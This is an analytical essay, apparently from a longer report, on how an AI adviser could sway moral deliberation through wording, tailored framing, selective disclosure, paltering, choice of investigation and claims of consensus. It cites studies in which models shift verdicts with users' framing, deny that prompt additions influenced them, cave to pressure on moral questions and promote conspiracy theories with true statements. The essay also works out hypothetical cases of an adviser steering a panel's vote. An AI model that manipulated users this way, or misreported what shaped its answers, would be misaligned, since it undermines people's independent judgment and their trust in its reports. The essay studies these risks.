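2. If framing affects intuitions in some circumstances, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need support from inference.

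The second premise doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If a person would call diverting the trolley wrong under one wording and right under another, at least one of those judgments is mistaken.

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but thinks the second is too strong. People sometimes see things wrongly too, yet they are still justified in believing most of what they see. Intuitions are unreliable only if framing is sufficiently likely to have determined them, so the third premise would have to be that framing is this likely to determine them in many circumstances.

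Demaree-Cotton estimates how likely framing is to change a person's moral judgment by comparing the share of people who give an answer under each frame. If 90% of people call an action right under one frame and 20% do under another, there is a 70% chance that a randomly chosen person would have answered differently under the other frame. In real experiments the difference was usually much smaller. Where framing had a significant effect, about 80% of people on average would have given the same answer either way. The remaining 20% is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is enough to make a belief unjustified. Demaree-Cotton adds that framing has little or no effect on strongly held attitudes, such as those about abortion.

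McDonald and colleagues object that subtracting one approval rate from the other hides how individuals respond. Suppose 60% approve under one wording and 40% under the other. At least 20% of people would change their answer, but everyone might, if 60% approved only under the first wording and the other 40% only under the second. So at most 80% of people would keep the same answer, and the true figure could be lower. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, made a similar criticism and tested four types of framing effect on people who saw both versions. They concluded that their results strengthened the evidence that moral judgments are unreliable.

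The 80% figure is also limited evidence about wording, because most of the experiments behind it changed the order of cases. The only ones that changed the wording replaced "you" with a stranger such as "Jim", and only 66% to 75% of answers stayed the same. Demaree-Cotton thinks this change may be morally relevant, since readers know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. The calculation excludes the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's dilemmas because participants said what they would choose, which is not quite the same as judging what is right. Those experiments are still relevant to a panel that recommends a law, since the panel is also making a choice.

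Outside the laboratory, several frames may affect a judgment at once. If five independent frames each left 80% of judgments unchanged, only about a third would remain unchanged by all five. Demaree-Cotton discussed this possibility but knew of no research on how frames combine. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that framing would be a problem for moral judgment even if it affected only a minority of judgments, and only slightly.

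### When the adviser chooses the wording

Demaree-Cotton defends intuitions by treating people as random draws, which assumes that outside the laboratory hardly anyone knows whether a frame is present or which answer it favours. An AI adviser might have both pieces of information.

Suppose again that 60% of people approve under one wording and 40% under the other, and that nobody approves only under the less favourable wording. The wording then determines the answers of 20% of people overall. Among those who approve after hearing the favourable wording, the share is 20 out of 60, or one in three. In the original disease problem, the same calculation gives 50 out of 72, or 69%. Agreement an adviser obtains with the favourable wording is therefore less reliable than the average judgment.

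An adviser also does not need to sway most people to change the outcome. Suppose that, whatever the wording, sixteen of the forty panel members would support protection for digital minds and sixteen would oppose it, while the other eight would go along with whichever wording they heard. The panel then votes 24 to 16 for protection or 24 to 16 against it, depending on the adviser's wording, even though the wording does not affect the views of 80% of its members.

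The adviser can also concentrate on cases where opinions are weak. Few people have firm views on whether merging two copies of a digital mind kills one of them, and many of the questions in a long reflection would be like this. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau has insisted that no change of wording would alter his belief that torturing a child is wrong. He is surely right, but the stability of such familiar moral beliefs may be little help with the questions on which humanity most needs advice.

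Framing may affect people's judgments about which features of a case matter morally less than it affects their verdicts. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect these judgments. A panel could agree on a list of morally relevant features before hearing any case described, then check later arguments against it. The adviser's wording might still affect how much weight each feature gets.

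Personalised wording could have a larger effect than any single wording. Suppose 15 members of a 40-person panel always support protection, 15 always oppose it, and 10 can be swayed. Five of the 10 support it only when the adviser describes it as preventing cruelty, and the other five only when the adviser describes it as respecting rights. If everyone hears the same description, the panel splits 20 to 20 with either one, so an experiment comparing the two would find no framing effect. But an adviser that speaks to members privately can choose which description each of the 10 hears, and so produce a 25 to 15 vote either for or against protection.

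To tailor its wording to each member of a group, an adviser would have to write several accurate descriptions, predict how the member would respond to each, and pick accordingly. The prediction is doubtful because, according to McDonald and colleagues, it is unclear how much people differ in their susceptibility to framing. Demaree-Cotton suspects that personal characteristics matter somewhat, but in ways that depend on the context. If susceptibility varied mostly at random from one occasion to the next, a profile of the member would be of little use. But an adviser that had talked with someone for years would have far more data on that person than framing experiments have collected on any one participant.

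An AI adviser could also learn to describe the same option differently to different users without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains it on users' ratings, and users tend to prefer whichever accurate summary makes their decision feel easier. Training would then favour reassuring descriptions, and if the system can tell what reassures different kinds of user, it would favour different descriptions for each. More simply, the adviser could repeat each user's wording and so leave their framing unchanged. A user who asks about "switching off the program" would get an answer about switching off programs, and one who asks about "ending its life" would get an answer about ending lives.

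### How a user's framing comes back as advice

AI models' moral verdicts also change with the way people tell a story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite the posts and four others judge who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency, since they changed 4% to 13% of verdicts when they judged the same unedited post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%.

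Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter who seems responsible or what someone seems to have intended. A listener also has reason to treat a participant's account differently from a bystander's. So some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable. The changes were often substantial, though, with 58% of changed verdicts across all the edits to the stories switching between blaming the narrator and not blaming them. Verdicts that nobody was at fault were the least stable.

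In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious, and asked whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of the question, three of the four blamed him. Self-justification tended to backfire across the whole set of posts. So the way a user tells a story can determine the answer, though not always in the direction the user intended.

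The way the user asked for a verdict mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the models to choose from a fixed list of verdicts, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When they supplied only the story, this fell to 9.2%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. People who confide in a chatbot usually do something closer to just telling the story.

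*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) examines how short additions to a question affect models' moral choices. In one task, models chose which of two groups to save from death, sometimes after reading that the user would personally prefer to save one of them. Across three sets of questions, additions like this changed how often models chose an option by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2.5 points from just repeating the question. These are not strictly framing effects, because the additions supply new information, but a user's preference has no obvious bearing on who deserves rescue.

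Some additions to the question pushed models in the opposite direction to the one intended. Blandfort and colleagues asked the models whether anything in the question was meant to influence them. In 78% of the cases where an addition had significantly backfired, the model identified it but denied that it had made any difference. Most of this evidence comes from GPT-5.2, though, and DeepSeek usually admitted the effect in its few cases. Even so, users can't rely on asking an adviser whether their wording affected its answer.

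A model's moral judgment can change depending on whether it is asked if someone should do something or if they should not. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models both versions of 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. When asked whether he should rob it, the American commercial models agreed 40% of the time, but when asked whether he should not, they disagreed 98% of the time. These figures overstate the inconsistency, because the models had to commit to an answer before explaining it, and human coders found that 38% of the responses counted as endorsements were not real ones. Elkins and Chun point out that an analyst who consults a model on behalf of a committee could determine the recommendation by how they phrase the question.

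Reasoning before answering helps with some of these problems. It reduced one model's sensitivity in Elkins and Chun's test by 57%. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain and loss wordings. The paper itself tested models that answer directly and found that letting them read more about a decision rarely removed the effect. But reasoning did not make models stable in general. In Blandfort and colleagues' rescue task, it weakened the influence of users' preferences and emotional appeals but greatly strengthened the influence of biased examples. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when only the format of the request changed.

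A person who has quarrelled with a friend may describe the quarrel to an AI adviser, receive a verdict that depends on the description, and mistake it for an independent opinion. A second adviser given the same description may repeat the error. Arguing with the verdict may not help either. According to *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), models under pressure to change an answer are selective about when they give in on factual questions, but not on moral ones.

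A better check is for the user to retell the story as the friend would and see whether the verdict changes. This takes some honesty, and the user may not know what the friend would say. The user could ask the adviser to write the friend's version, but the adviser would then choose the wording.

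## Misleading with true statements

Even an adviser that words every fact as neutrally as possible has to decide which facts to mention. Selective disclosure means saying only true things but choosing which ones to say. The first panel's adviser left the practical drawbacks of protecting digital minds to the last day. If it had never mentioned them, everything it said would still have been true.

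### Lying, paltering and summarising

A used-car seller who knows that the transmission is faulty can lie and say it works well, or can leave it unmentioned. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) adds a third option, paltering, which means making true statements that create a false impression. In one of its examples, a recruiter is negotiating salary with the only suitable candidate found. The recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Both statements are true, but they suggest that the recruiter could easily hire someone else.

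In Harvard's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Rogers says a palterer knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion. Selective disclosure is broader, because it can be unintentional and can lead people to a true conclusion. An AI adviser might leave out the case against protection because users rated one-sided answers highly, with nothing in the system that amounts to knowing the answer misleads.

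Every summary leaves things out, so selection can't be wrong in itself. A reasonable test is whether the listener would reach roughly the same conclusion after hearing everything. A summary of research on machine consciousness can omit the researchers' names and pass this test, but it fails if it omits that half the experiments found nothing. The test is hard to apply to a real moral question because nobody has heard everything that bears on it. The way selection works is easier to see in an invented case where the number and strength of the considerations are known.

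### Ten considerations

Suppose exactly ten independent, equally strong considerations bear on whether the law should protect digital minds, with five on each side. Each consideration in favour is twice as probable if protection is right as if it is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 2), so it doubles the odds that protection is right. Each consideration against halves those odds. A panel member who starts at 50% and hears all ten ends at 50%, because the doublings and halvings cancel.

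If the adviser mentions only the five considerations in favour, and the member takes them at face value, the odds double five times, from 1:1 to 32:1, a probability of about 97%. An adviser that mentions only the other five would leave the same member at 3%.

| Considerations mentioned | Odds that protection is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five for, none against | 32:1 | 97% |
| Five for, one against | 16:1 | 94% |
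| Five for, two against | 8:1 | 89% |
| Five for, three against | 4:1 | 80% |
| Five for, four against | 2:1 | 67% |
| Five for, five against | 1:1 | 50% |

An adviser that volunteers two serious objections to its own case may seem balanced, but it still leaves the member at 89%.

Now suppose the member knows that there are ten considerations and that the adviser mentions only those in favour. When she hears five, she can work out that the other five are against, so she stays at 50%. She has heard the same five facts as the member who reached 97%, and differs only in what she believes about how the adviser chose them.

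### Why silence can give a seller away

Economists have shown that, under some conditions, a biased speaker gains nothing by hiding information from listeners who reason this way. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of someone selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller is not allowed to lie about the number of apples in a box but can be vague or say nothing.

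A seller whose box holds 100 apples will say so, to get the best price. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 does better to say so too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak. Buyers therefore take silence to mean that the box is empty, and "at least six apples" to mean exactly six. This is called the unravelling result, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar one for a salesman with several pieces of information about a product. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

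If unravelling worked for AI advisers, a ban on lying would be enough to stop selective disclosure. But it depends on several conditions:

- Buyers can check the seller's statements cheaply. Grossman points out that nobody can easily verify a doctor's claim to be "the best", because it is too vague.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information. Otherwise silence might only mean ignorance.
- Buyers know what the seller wants them to believe.
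- Buyers can tell when something is missing. Milgrom's model in effect lets them verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".
- Buyers have time to take everything in. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, and finds that the salesman may then report just the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact reported.

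Buyers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another or keep quiet. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other player to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many of the uninformed players were not sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. Someone who buys apples gets that feedback on opening the box, but a panel that has voted on digital minds may never find out what its adviser left out.

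### When nobody knows how many arguments exist

The member who stayed at 50% knew that there were ten considerations. Suppose instead that she knows only that her adviser mentions every consideration in favour of protection and none against. If she hears five true statements in favour, how confident she should be depends on how many considerations exist. If there are five, all of them favour protection, and she should be 97% confident. If there are ten, she should be at 50%. If there are fifteen, the adviser has left out ten objections, and she should be at 3%.

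She can still reason about the total number of considerations. Suppose each one has a two-thirds chance of favouring protection if protection is right, and a one-third chance if it is wrong. If she thought beforehand that totals of five, ten and fifteen were equally likely, then after hearing the five she should be about 44% confident that protection is right, slightly less than before, even though all five were good arguments for it. Few people would respond to an adviser in this way, and fewer still would know which totals to consider, because nobody has a complete list of the considerations that bear on digital minds.

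Milgrom did not explore the case where the number of facts is unknown. Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, analyses an expert who can prove that each argument is sound but can't prove that there are no others. The expert is either honest, and reveals every argument, or biased towards one option. A biased expert hides some of the opposing arguments but usually not all of them, because an honest expert would rarely find that every argument supported the same option. Dziuda mentions an advertisement for the software dBase IV in which the seller admitted that the product cost more than its rival and handled errors less well.

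A listener who understands this strategy can't learn much from the objections the expert volunteers. Unless the report is very balanced, she should judge it only by the number of arguments on the side she suspects the expert of favouring. If she doesn't know which side that is and the expert offers few arguments, she should ignore them all. Dziuda also finds that a biased expert exaggerates more when the listener expects honesty. People who have come to rely on an AI adviser may well expect honesty from it. Listeners who know the subject do better because they have a better idea of how many arguments to expect.

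A member who is this suspicious of every adviser, and treats every omission as a concealed objection, will misjudge an honest summary. An adviser may leave something out because it has run out of space or lacks the information.

Making AI advisers compete may work better than treating them with suspicion. Dziuda cites a result by Milgrom and Roberts that two experts with exactly opposed interests will together reveal everything, since each gains by supplying what the other left out. A panel could therefore instruct one AI adviser to argue for protection and another to argue against it. This would help with arguments that one side wants to hide, but not with arguments that neither adviser thinks of, and two advisers that learned from similar texts risk missing the same ones.

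### Persuading someone who sees every finding

Someone who decides what to investigate can influence a listener even if the listener sees every finding and reasons perfectly about it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but he must report all the results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

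Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict only the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an imperfect investigation. The judge will convict on an incriminating result only if at least half the people who get it are guilty. To get as many convictions as possible, he designs the investigation to incriminate all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones.

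| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
| Exonerating | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 of 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty. If the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, the probability that each incriminated defendant was guilty would fall below half, and she would convict nobody. Her beliefs are correct. She assigns a 50% probability of guilt to the 60 she convicts and 0% to the other 40, which averages to the original 30%. But she gets only 70 verdicts right, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

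This differs from selective disclosure because the prosecutor reports every finding. He influences the judge earlier, by choosing which investigation to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor therefore complies fully with *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Treating silence as suspicious doesn't help the judge either, since he withholds nothing. She would need another source of evidence, such as a witness he hadn't planned for.

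An AI adviser could influence the digital-minds panel in the same way. Suppose the panel's members think there is a 30% chance that a system can suffer, and they will recommend protecting it if that chance reaches 50%. The adviser proposes a behavioural test that every system capable of suffering would pass, along with three in seven of those that can't suffer. It explains these error rates and reports the result honestly. The panel will then recommend protection 60% of the time. If the adviser could have proposed a more discriminating test, the panel was mistaken to let it choose the test.

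The method works on the judge because a verdict is all or nothing. If she instead set sentences in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be the same whatever the prosecutor investigated. A stricter standard of proof also weakens the method. If the judge convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 90%, the investigation could incriminate only about three innocent people along with the 30 guilty, and she would convict about a third of defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication, including one that allows lies, would get a judge who reasons this well to convict more than 60% of defendants. Real listeners are easier to influence when they misjudge how someone selected the evidence.

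### Accurate stories about vaccines

True statements misled many people on Facebook about COVID-19 vaccines. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much different posts reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated, by combining how many people saw each post with how persuasive it was. According to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, unflagged posts that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times the impact of posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation.

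A flagged post had more effect on each person who saw it than an unflagged one, but far fewer people saw flagged posts. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. More than 50 million people saw the article on Facebook, and it got over six times as many views as all the flagged posts combined. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, the best predictor of a story's persuasive effect was how strongly it implied that vaccines were a health risk.

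A single death soon after vaccination is weak evidence about a vaccine given to many millions of people. Suppose one healthy adult in 100,000 dies in any two-week period. Among 100 million people, about 1,000 would die within two weeks of vaccination even if the vaccine were harmless. Journalists could accurately report many such deaths whether or not the vaccine was dangerous, so one report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Readers who don't consider how many people were vaccinated will treat it as much stronger evidence.

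Fact-checkers who look for false statements will miss stories that mislead with true ones. They would also miss the problem if an AI adviser told millions of users about one memorable case of a chatbot apparently in distress without mentioning how many conversations had shown no such distress.

### Telling a persuasive AI to be accurate

The most direct evidence on AI systems comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, a total of 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated it again. In all but one experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

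| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

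When the models could lie, some were better at promoting conspiracy theories and others at debunking them. GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Truth had an advantage in other respects. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to another AI model that rebutted the false claims, and ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

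In the remaining experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but hardly changed its success at debunking them. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

Part of the drop came from the model failing to argue for the theory, which happened in about 15% of those conversations. It often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as it was without the instruction. This comparison is exploratory and uses two separately recruited groups of participants, but the difference is large.

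The model still persuaded people of false theories with mostly true statements. Belief in the theory rose by about 5 points even in the quarter of accurate-only conversations rated most accurate. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was paltering, by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. They argue that the "local" truth of each claim may be only a weak guide to the "global" truth of the conclusion.

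### Why a truth rule may protect less on moral questions

An instruction to be accurate had such a large effect partly because most of the facts supported one side. Costello and colleagues checked the theories that participants had named and found 91% of them false. A model arguing for a false theory soon runs short of true statements that support it, but in arguments about digital minds, many true statements support each side. The advisers to both original panels followed a rule against false statements, and the panels still reached opposite recommendations. A more capable adviser would probably find more true considerations to choose from.

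The adviser can also influence how much weight the panel gives to each consideration. Suppose it describes all ten considerations from the earlier example accurately, but gives vivid detail for the five in favour and only a sentence for each of the five against. A member then multiplies her odds by 2.5, instead of 2, for each consideration in favour, and divides them by only 1.6 for each one against. Her odds become (2.5/1.6)⁵, or about 9.3 to 1, so her confidence rises from 50% to 90%.

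A fact-checker can't correct this, because there is no agreed standard for how much weight each consideration deserves. Panel members can verify that someone could copy a digital mind a million times overnight, but they can't verify in the same way that this matters more than whether the mind suffers. Costello and colleagues' automated fact-checking set aside normative evaluations. That is sensible in a study of factual accuracy, but those evaluations often decide the answer to a moral question.

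A true statement can also mislead by implying that it is relevant. Earlier societies confidently denied slaves moral concern, but people disagree about whether that history bears on the moral status of software. An adviser that recounts it without comment implies that it does, while a critic who calls the comparison misleading is also taking a position on what digital minds are.

Corrections would also be harder. In the experiments, the second AI model read the first conversation and had instructions to rebut each false claim in it. If an adviser misleads people only through selection and emphasis, it makes no false claims to rebut. Someone would have to supply the missing considerations and argue about their importance, which also involves choosing what to include and emphasize.

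A truth rule is still useful on moral questions, since many moral disagreements depend partly on facts. If half the panel opposes protection because they wrongly believe the law would make it illegal to switch off a laptop, an accurate adviser will change some votes. The rule also prevents an adviser from inventing a study or a quotation, which members could rarely detect during a conversation.

A developer could go further and tell an adviser not to create false impressions by any means. For factual questions this is a clear improvement, because people can compare the impression with the facts. But to apply the rule to how suffering should be weighed against liability, the adviser would need to know how much each matters, which is what the panel is trying to decide. A more practical rule would be to ask informed people on each side which considerations they think are strongest, and require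 the adviser to mention them all. This would make it much harder to leave out five of the ten considerations, although the adviser would still have some influence over how heavily each one counted.

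## Presenting a moral question as settled or open

Before giving any arguments, an AI adviser can present a moral question as settled, as disputed among reasonable people, or as a matter of taste. This framing can suggest whether there is anything left to discuss, even if the adviser then mentions every important consideration.

Suppose a panel member asks an AI adviser whether it is wrong to delete a digital mind that wants to continue. If the adviser begins with "Ethicists largely agree that it is", and she trusts the adviser, she can accept the answer and move on. If it begins with "Thoughtful people disagree about this", she will probably ask for the case on each side. If it begins with "That depends on what you value", she will consult her own preferences and have little reason to listen to arguments, because the question now looks like a matter of taste.

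Calling a moral question a matter of taste discourages people from changing their minds, even though it sounds modest. If 24 of the 40 members oppose protection when they hear this, about 24 will probably still oppose it at the end of the deliberation.

### Two accurate summaries of one survey

An adviser can present the same evidence as a sign of either agreement or dispute. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of academic philosophers that included a question about whether it is permissible to eat animals or animal products in ordinary circumstances.

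| Answer | Accept or lean toward it |
|---|---|
| Omnivorism (both are permissible) | 48.0% |
| Vegetarianism (only animal products are permissible) | 26.5% |
| Veganism (neither is permissible) | 18.4% |
| Other | 9.9% |

The total exceeds 100% because some philosophers chose more than one answer. An adviser could summarise the table like this:

> The most common view among philosophers is that eating meat and other animal products is permissible. It has nearly twice the support of any other view. Fewer than one in five philosophers think people should give up both.

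It could also say this:

> Philosophers are almost evenly divided about eating meat. About 48% think it is permissible, and about 45% think it is not.

Both summaries are accurate. The one that suggests consensus compares omnivores with vegetarians and vegans separately, which divides the opponents of eating meat. The one that suggests dispute combines those two groups. An adviser could even suggest a consensus against eating meat by choosing different experts. Bourget and Chalmers cite an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues in which 60% of ethicists rated eating meat negatively, compared with 45% of other philosophers. In the 2020 survey, though, 49% of specialists in normative ethics favoured vegetarianism or veganism, only slightly more than among other philosophers.

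Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the survey, but only 23% completed it. The figures also include people who merely lean toward a view. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

The survey also asked which groups include conscious beings. Among philosophers, 82% rejected consciousness in current AI systems and 3% accepted it, while 39% accepted it in future AI systems and 27% rejected it. The second panel's adviser could say that philosophers overwhelmingly deny that AI systems are conscious, while the first panel's could say that more philosophers expect conscious AI than rule it out. "Current" meant the systems of 2020, so an adviser that quoted the 82% without the date would also mislead the panel about today's systems.

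### How perceived agreement changes moral judgments

People without philosophical training already treat some moral questions as having answers and others as matters of opinion. In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) asked 50 Princeton undergraduates how strongly they agreed with 26 statements, and whether each was true, false or an opinion. In a second experiment, they asked 76 people, nearly all Princeton undergraduates, whether there could be a correct answer about each statement.

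| Moral claim | Average agreement (1 to 6) | Called it true | Said it could have a correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 5.77 | 61% | 83% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 5.42 | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 4.36 | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 4.12 | 2% | 22% |

Strength of agreement can't fully explain these differences. Students agreed almost as strongly about charity as about robbery, but were much less likely to call the claim about charity true.

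The students' classifications also don't match how much philosophers agree. In the 2020 survey, 82% of philosophers considered abortion in the first three months permissible, a larger majority than the 63% who would divert the runaway trolley. Yet 92% of Goodwin and Darley's students called the permissibility of abortion an opinion. The students may have been thinking of the public dispute, which is far more evenly balanced.

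In a later experiment, described in *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (2009), Goodwin and Darley asked participants to rate how objective 12 moral beliefs were and estimate how many Americans shared each one. Across the beliefs, the two measures had a correlation of 0.84. This could mean that perceived agreement makes a belief seem objective, or that people who think a question has a right answer assume others have found it.

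To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary how much agreement participants hear about. Goodwin and Darley did this in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012) and found that perceived consensus makes a moral belief seem more objective. People who considered a belief objective were also less open to disagreement about it and thought worse of those who disagreed. An adviser that announces a consensus may therefore make the panel's majority less willing to listen to its minority.

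In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols (2020) found that people use consensus to judge whether a moral claim is true for everyone. They argue that consensus can be evidence of this, because many people reaching the same answer may indicate that there is a right one. In their final study, people who rejected universal moral truth still regarded very unusual positions as mistaken. So telling people that a question has no single right answer does not necessarily make them think that every answer is equally good.

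People may also infer what is acceptable from what is common. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told 2,671 participants across six studies that either 20% or 80% of people behaved in a certain way, and participants revised their beliefs about what people approve of. An adviser that reports only how many companies delete digital minds could have a similar effect.

All these experiments concern moral or social judgments. Consensus messaging, which tells people how many others or how many experts agree, more often concerns facts. In a study of climate change, Goldberg and colleagues (2020) cite evidence that telling people what others do can encourage them to recycle and save energy. They consider it less clear how much agreement within a person's own group affects beliefs on a subject that politically divides Americans. Results about climate science may not carry over to moral questions,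 because scientists can point to measurements that do not depend on anyone's opinion.

A simulation suggests how an adviser's signal might affect a whole society. *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, by Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, models 1,000 people who each hold one of two opposing beliefs. Universalists think only one belief can be right, and switch if they estimate that at least 70% of people disagree with them. Relativists think both can be right, and do not switch unless they first become universalists, which happens when they see at least 95% agreement.

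In Sytsma and colleagues' model, when everyone started as a universalist (someone who thinks a moral question has one right answer), the population quickly became unanimous unless it began split almost exactly in half. When everyone started as a relativist, it became unanimous only if initial support for the belief was below 32% or above 64%. An adviser that persuades people a question has one right answer might therefore speed up agreement without giving them any reason to prefer either answer. However, the model assumes that universalists follow large majorities, and Sytsma and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not.

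### False balance and premature closure

False balance means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or arguments clearly favour one of them. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) points out that it often comes from journalists' wish to be fair, and cites research finding that false claims can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies them. The opposite error, premature closure, is presenting a question as settled while good reasons for doubt remain.

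An AI adviser telling Americans in 1850 that educated people disagreed about slavery would have described the debate accurately but created a false balance, because the arguments against slavery were already far better.

Other cases show the danger of treating a moral question as settled too early. In 1927, when eugenics had wide support among scientists and reformers, the US Supreme Court voted eight to one in *Buck v. Bell* to uphold the compulsory sterilisation of people whom officials classed as "feeble-minded". In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people; by 2021, 94% did. An adviser that treated expert opinion in 1927 or public opinion in 1958 as settling the matter would have endorsed views that almost everyone now rejects.

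Much moral agreement has lasted, such as the agreement that murder is wrong, so these cases don't make consensus worthless. Its value depends partly on whether people reached their views independently, which *Simulating Metaethics* (Becklloyd and Sytsma, 2019) examines. Suppose each of ten experts has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and eight of them say yes. If they judged independently, and yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of yes are 1.5⁸ to 1.5², or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. If the eight all copied one teacher, who also had a 60% chance of being right, they count as one opinion against two, and the probability of yes is only 40%.

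If a widely used AI adviser takes the teacher's place, surveys will later find more agreement, and the next adviser can cite those surveys. The experts may also exclude the people with the most at stake. People who faced sterilisation had no say in the scientific consensus about eugenics, and digital minds would have no say on a panel of forty citizens.

Training can make an AI adviser more likely to treat moral questions as settled too soon. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a language model for the quality of its moral arguments. The model then committed to verdicts more readily, and its verdicts changed less when the researchers reordered the material. But it also accepted users' framing more often and became less accurate on a test of identifying the morals of fables. A developer who checked only the consistency of its verdicts would have thought its moral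 judgment had improved.

False balance can cause harm by delaying a decision, though it may look like the safer mistake because it leaves people free to find the right answer later. If digital minds can suffer, for example, some will suffer while the panel hears a balanced debate about a question it could have settled.

### What companies tell their models

OpenAI's rulebook for its models' behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), sets defaults for balancing political neutrality with helping users explore ideas, because a model that worked out the balance in every conversation would be less predictable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two such defaults, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Users can override both, for instance by asking for only one side's case.

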